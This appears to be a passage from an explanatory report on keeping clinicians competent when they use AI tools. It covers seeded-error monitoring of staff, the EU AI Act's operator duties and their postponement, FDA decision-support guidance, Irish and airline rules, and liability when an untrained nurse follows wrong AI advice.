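An expert can take a short test without the tool every few months and practise if her score falls below her own baseline. A trainee's baseline is too low to serve as the standard, so the hospital has to compare her with the standard for the job and withhold or limit the tool until she meets it.

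### What to monitor once the tool is in use

Usage figures are easy to collect but are a poor measure of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use are much better at showing how people apply existing skills than whether they are forming new ones. A hospital could record 100 clinicians logging in every day and still not know whether any of them could manage if the system went down.

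Users' own ratings are not much better. At Stanford, only about 5% of users rated ChatEHR's answers. About 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Yet when Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries of all kinds, they estimated that each contained an average of 2.33 statements that the record contradicted or did not support. Users may have found some of these errors too minor to matter and missed others.

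Shah and colleagues recommend recording both overrides and agreements. An override rate is most useful as a warning that something has changed. If nurses overrode 12% of alarms in January and 4% in June, the tool may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking. A reviewer can find out which by checking a random sample of the alarms the nurses accepted.

Seeded errors test more directly whether operators notice when the AI is wrong. Airport security already uses this method. Software adds fictional images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. A radiology department could similarly add old scans with wrong AI marks to the day's work and reveal each one as soon as the radiologist has answered. Seeded cases must never lead to treatment, so they should come from closed records, not from patients waiting for results. Staff should know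 that seeded errors exist, though not when to expect them. At the bedside, where staff may act within seconds, simulation is safer.

By pooling results across a department, a hospital can use a small number of seeded errors to detect when staff start missing more of them. Suppose the staff together see 30 seeded errors a month and normally catch 90% of them. If the hospital investigates whenever they catch 22 or fewer, it will have a false alarm in less than 1% of months. If the true catch rate drops to 70%, it will notice within one month 72% of the time and within two months 92% of the time. One seeded error per person per month would be enough for a department of 30, but far too few to judge any individual.

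The hospital should also seed some correct advice on difficult cases, as in the approval test. Otherwise staff could learn to reject anything unusual, and the monitoring would record this as an improvement.

The hospital should then break the results down by experience. Ten newcomers would take three months to produce 30 results, so the hospital may want to give them seeded errors more often. If only the newcomers' results fall, that suggests a problem with their training or supervision. If everyone's results fall in the same month, the hospital should first find out whether the software has changed.

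## What do laws and regulators require of operators and their employers?

The main laws on AI don't require hospitals to test and monitor their operators in this way. The European Union's AI Act has rules about the people who use AI, but it sets no pass mark for them. In the United States, the FDA regulates products and largely leaves the training of hospital staff to their employers. Airline pilots, by contrast, have to prove their competence repeatedly.

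### Three layers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, puts duties on "providers", who supply AI systems, and "deployers", the organisations that use them. A hospital that buys a mammogram classifier is a deployer. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to most AI systems, but Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, software for emergency triage and some tools for running power grids.

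Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The employer must also monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant to the system's purpose. A hospital that lets its software send an outdated medication list to a high-risk tool could therefore be breaking the law as well as putting patients at risk.

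Together, the two articles cover much of what the Patriot crews lacked, including knowledge of the system's limits and authority to override it, but neither requires an operator to be able to do the task without the tool. The Act does not define "necessary" competence, so each employer has to decide what is enough and defend that decision if an inspector asks. A supplier might try to address automation bias with an on-screen warning, but warnings did not improve people's judgement in the experiments described earlier.

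These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency triage. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, so Article 26 will not apply to a radiology department's classifier until then.

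A supplier that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act has stricter rules for tools intended for public authorities.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. But it lets the European Commission limit the design duty in Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It does not let the Commission limit the employer's duty in Article 26. Very little of the Act applies directly to AI in aircraft, which have their own safety law, and the Act excludes military systems.

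### From ensuring AI literacy to supporting it

The European Union's amendment changed Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Suppliers and employers originally had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

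Employers still have to take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, and of the setting where they will use the AI. The duty also covers non-staff who operate AI on the employer's behalf, so a hospital cannot leave out its agency nurses. Even under the softer wording, a single training video for everyone from the newest nurse to the head of radiology might not be enough.

The regulation's preamble says the change was made because businesses had told the EU that strict literacy duties did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data indicated that the duties were an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. For example, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements does not need the same training programme as an intensive-care unit. The preamble adds that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not there are penalties for neglecting it. The Commission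 must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and both the Commission and the member states must help employers comply.

The argument against the change is that employers now have to make an effort but don't have to achieve a result. A hospital could show an inspector its course materials and attendance records without knowing whether any of its staff can spot a wrong answer. Under the old wording, the inspector could ask whether staff had reached a "sufficient" level. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old wording also required employers to act only to their "best extent" and set no test.

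Neither version of Article 4 requires employers in safety-critical work to measure the results of their training. It is reasonable not to make employers guarantee those results, since even a long approval test passes some people who are not ready, but the EU could still have required them to measure. Both versions are also about general AI literacy, and in the experiments described earlier, a text on how ChatGPT works did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

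The softer wording matters most for general-purpose LLMs. If a supplier does not intend its chatbot for diagnosis, the chatbot is probably not a medical device and therefore not high-risk on that ground. Article 4 may then be the only one of these three articles that applies when a doctor asks the chatbot about a patient.

A hospital that adapts a chatbot for diagnosis may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a supplier's duties. The European Union's revised Article 25 then requires the original supplier to tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes". The original supplier has no such duty if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and the hospital would then have to discover the chatbot's weaknesses largely by itself.

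### Can a professional check the recommendation?

In the United States, a central question is whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some of it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA set out its current reading of the exemption in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are law. Software is exempt only if it

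- does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor;
- works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
- supports a health professional's decision or recommends something to her, without replacing her judgement;
- lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A mammogram classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but the same software would remain a regulated device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm that warns a nurse that a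 patient is about to deteriorate would therefore normally be a device too. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision becomes "time critical".

The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it says is worse in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. It cites only one 2004 conference paper for this, which is thin support for an important rule, but time pressure also increased reliance in the pathologists' experiment.

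FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, describes the January changes. The FDA kept the four criteria but no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software might name one antibiotic, where before it would have needed to list several. This saves an expert time, but a novice may not know the alternatives.

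The fourth criterion also depends on who is using the software. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended user, explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and show when information about a patient is missing. In its examples, the intended professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence behind the recommendation. The FDA says developers may need to test this with users in some cases.

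Boeing's assumptions about pilots showed that expecting operators to be able to do something is not evidence that they can. A supplier may be able to avoid device regulation because a typical specialist could check its software's recommendations, even if a newly qualified nurse on the same ward could not. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for this exemption, so the law makes more allowance for lay people's inexperience than for a junior professional's.

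The rules for LLMs are still undecided. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

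Assessing a model the way doctors are assessed could reveal gaps in its knowledge, but in the trial described earlier, exam scores were a poor guide to how well members of the public did when using a model. A competency test would need to include operators as well as the model.

### Irish guidance and airline rules

In July 2026, Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) published the country's first national guidance on AI in health and social care. The guidance is advice that supplements the EU's rules, and its stated purpose is to promote awareness and good practice. It covers all services in the sector and has four principles: accountability, a human rights-based approach, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness. HIQA treats accountability as the foundation and wants services to have clear lines of responsibility when they use AI. The legal duties come from the AI Act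 and other legislation, which an Irish bill is meant to put into effect "without adding national requirements".

The guidance may be most useful for risks that the AI Act does not directly address. The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks 'deskilling' health sector staff, report warns* (2026) highlights the guidance's warning about lost skills. Articles 14 and 26 of the Act contain no duty to keep staff in practice at working without the tool.

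US airline rules are much more specific. Under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, a captain needs a qualification for the type of aircraft and must pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training in between. Pilots also practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, which prepares them for failures in the information that they and the automation depend on.

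The same rules limit what newcomers can do. Two pilots normally cannot fly together unless at least one has 75 hours of airline flying on that type of aircraft. If the co-pilot has fewer than 100 hours on the type, the captain generally has to handle take-offs and landings in difficult conditions, such as poor visibility or a strong crosswind. A hospital could similarly never staff a night shift entirely with people who are new to a tool.

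| Rule | Who needs training | Standard | Evidence required | Test with the least experienced user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI for the organisation | No fixed level | Measures that support AI literacy, but no exam | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People who oversee a high-risk system | "Necessary" competence and training | No set exam; the employer has to justify its choice of people | No |
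| FDA guidance on decision support | No training duty; the supplier names the intended professional | Enough training to understand the basis of the advice | Information for users, and usability tests in some cases | No |
| HIQA guidance | No training duty in HIQA's announcement | Good practice under four principles | No exam in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| US airline rules | Every airline pilot | Competence on the type of aircraft | Regular checks and simulator training | Yes, since each pilot has to pass |

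The table covers the FDA's guidance on exempt software. Manufacturers of regulated devices may also have to do the usability tests described earlier.

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to a rule about novices. As part of managing risk, the supplier of a high-risk system has to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of users. A regulator could cite this when asking for test results from newly qualified staff, but the article does not require suppliers to run such tests. Even the airline rules do not require anyone to measure whether a pilot does better with the automation than without it. They also suit a job in which people work with one type of aircraft for years, not with several tools in one shift.

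### Who is responsible for the harm?

If an agency nurse with no training in a tool follows its wrong advice and a patient suffers harm, the patient might have a claim against the nurse, the hospital or the supplier. Who pays compensation depends mostly on each country's own law, and the AI Act does not determine it.

Inexperience is often a poor defence. In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The oxygen monitor gave misleading readings, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The Court of Appeal judged the junior doctor by the standard of his post, not his experience. But he had asked a senior doctor to check his work, and the court held the senior doctor negligent for missing the mistake. It held the health authority responsible for the senior doctor's negligence. The House of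 Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's injury.

The case involved no AI and does not bind courts in other countries, but a court could reason the same way about a junior who follows a wrong score. It would matter whether she asked for help and whether anyone was available to give it. Employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence, so the hospital would often have to pay. With an agency nurse, the hospital and the agency may disagree about which of them is liable as her employer.

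The patient could also argue that the hospital was itself at fault for letting an untrained person use the tool. Article 26 should strengthen that argument once it applies. The patient would normally still have to show that training would have prevented the harm, and the evidence on training makes this difficult. The hospital could point out that doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. It might be easier for the patient to show that a locked login or a call to a senior doctor would have prevented the harm.

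From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will treat software, including AI, as a product. For tools that reach the market after that date, an injured patient will have to prove that the tool was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. If a defect and a nurse's mistake both contributed to the harm, the nurse's mistake will not reduce what the supplier owes the patient.

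It is much less clear when wrong advice amounts to a defect. A tool that is right in 95% of cases may be working exactly as its supplier described when it gives a wrong answer. The case of the nurse who left diltiazem out of her question is even harder, because the LLM's answer was reasonable for the patient she described. Her lawyer might say that a safe product would have prompted her for a full medication list, while the supplier would blame her or the hospital. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

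Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations representing US healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The organisations argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The argument is good when it concerns faults in the model or its hidden settings, which a doctor cannot inspect, but weaker for matters that only the hospital controls, such as who may log in and whether a senior doctor is available by phone at night. The FDA can put duties on manufacturers, but courts usually decide negligence claims under state law.

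Clinicians also face a risk if they reject advice that turns out to be right. Blaming operators only for following wrong advice would encourage them to reject too much, and blaming them only for overriding the tool would encourage them to accept everything.

Any of these disputes will depend on what the nurse typed, which version of the software she used and what training she had received. Article 26 will require employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Patients often sue much later, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show whether the nurse, the tool or its own training was at fault.
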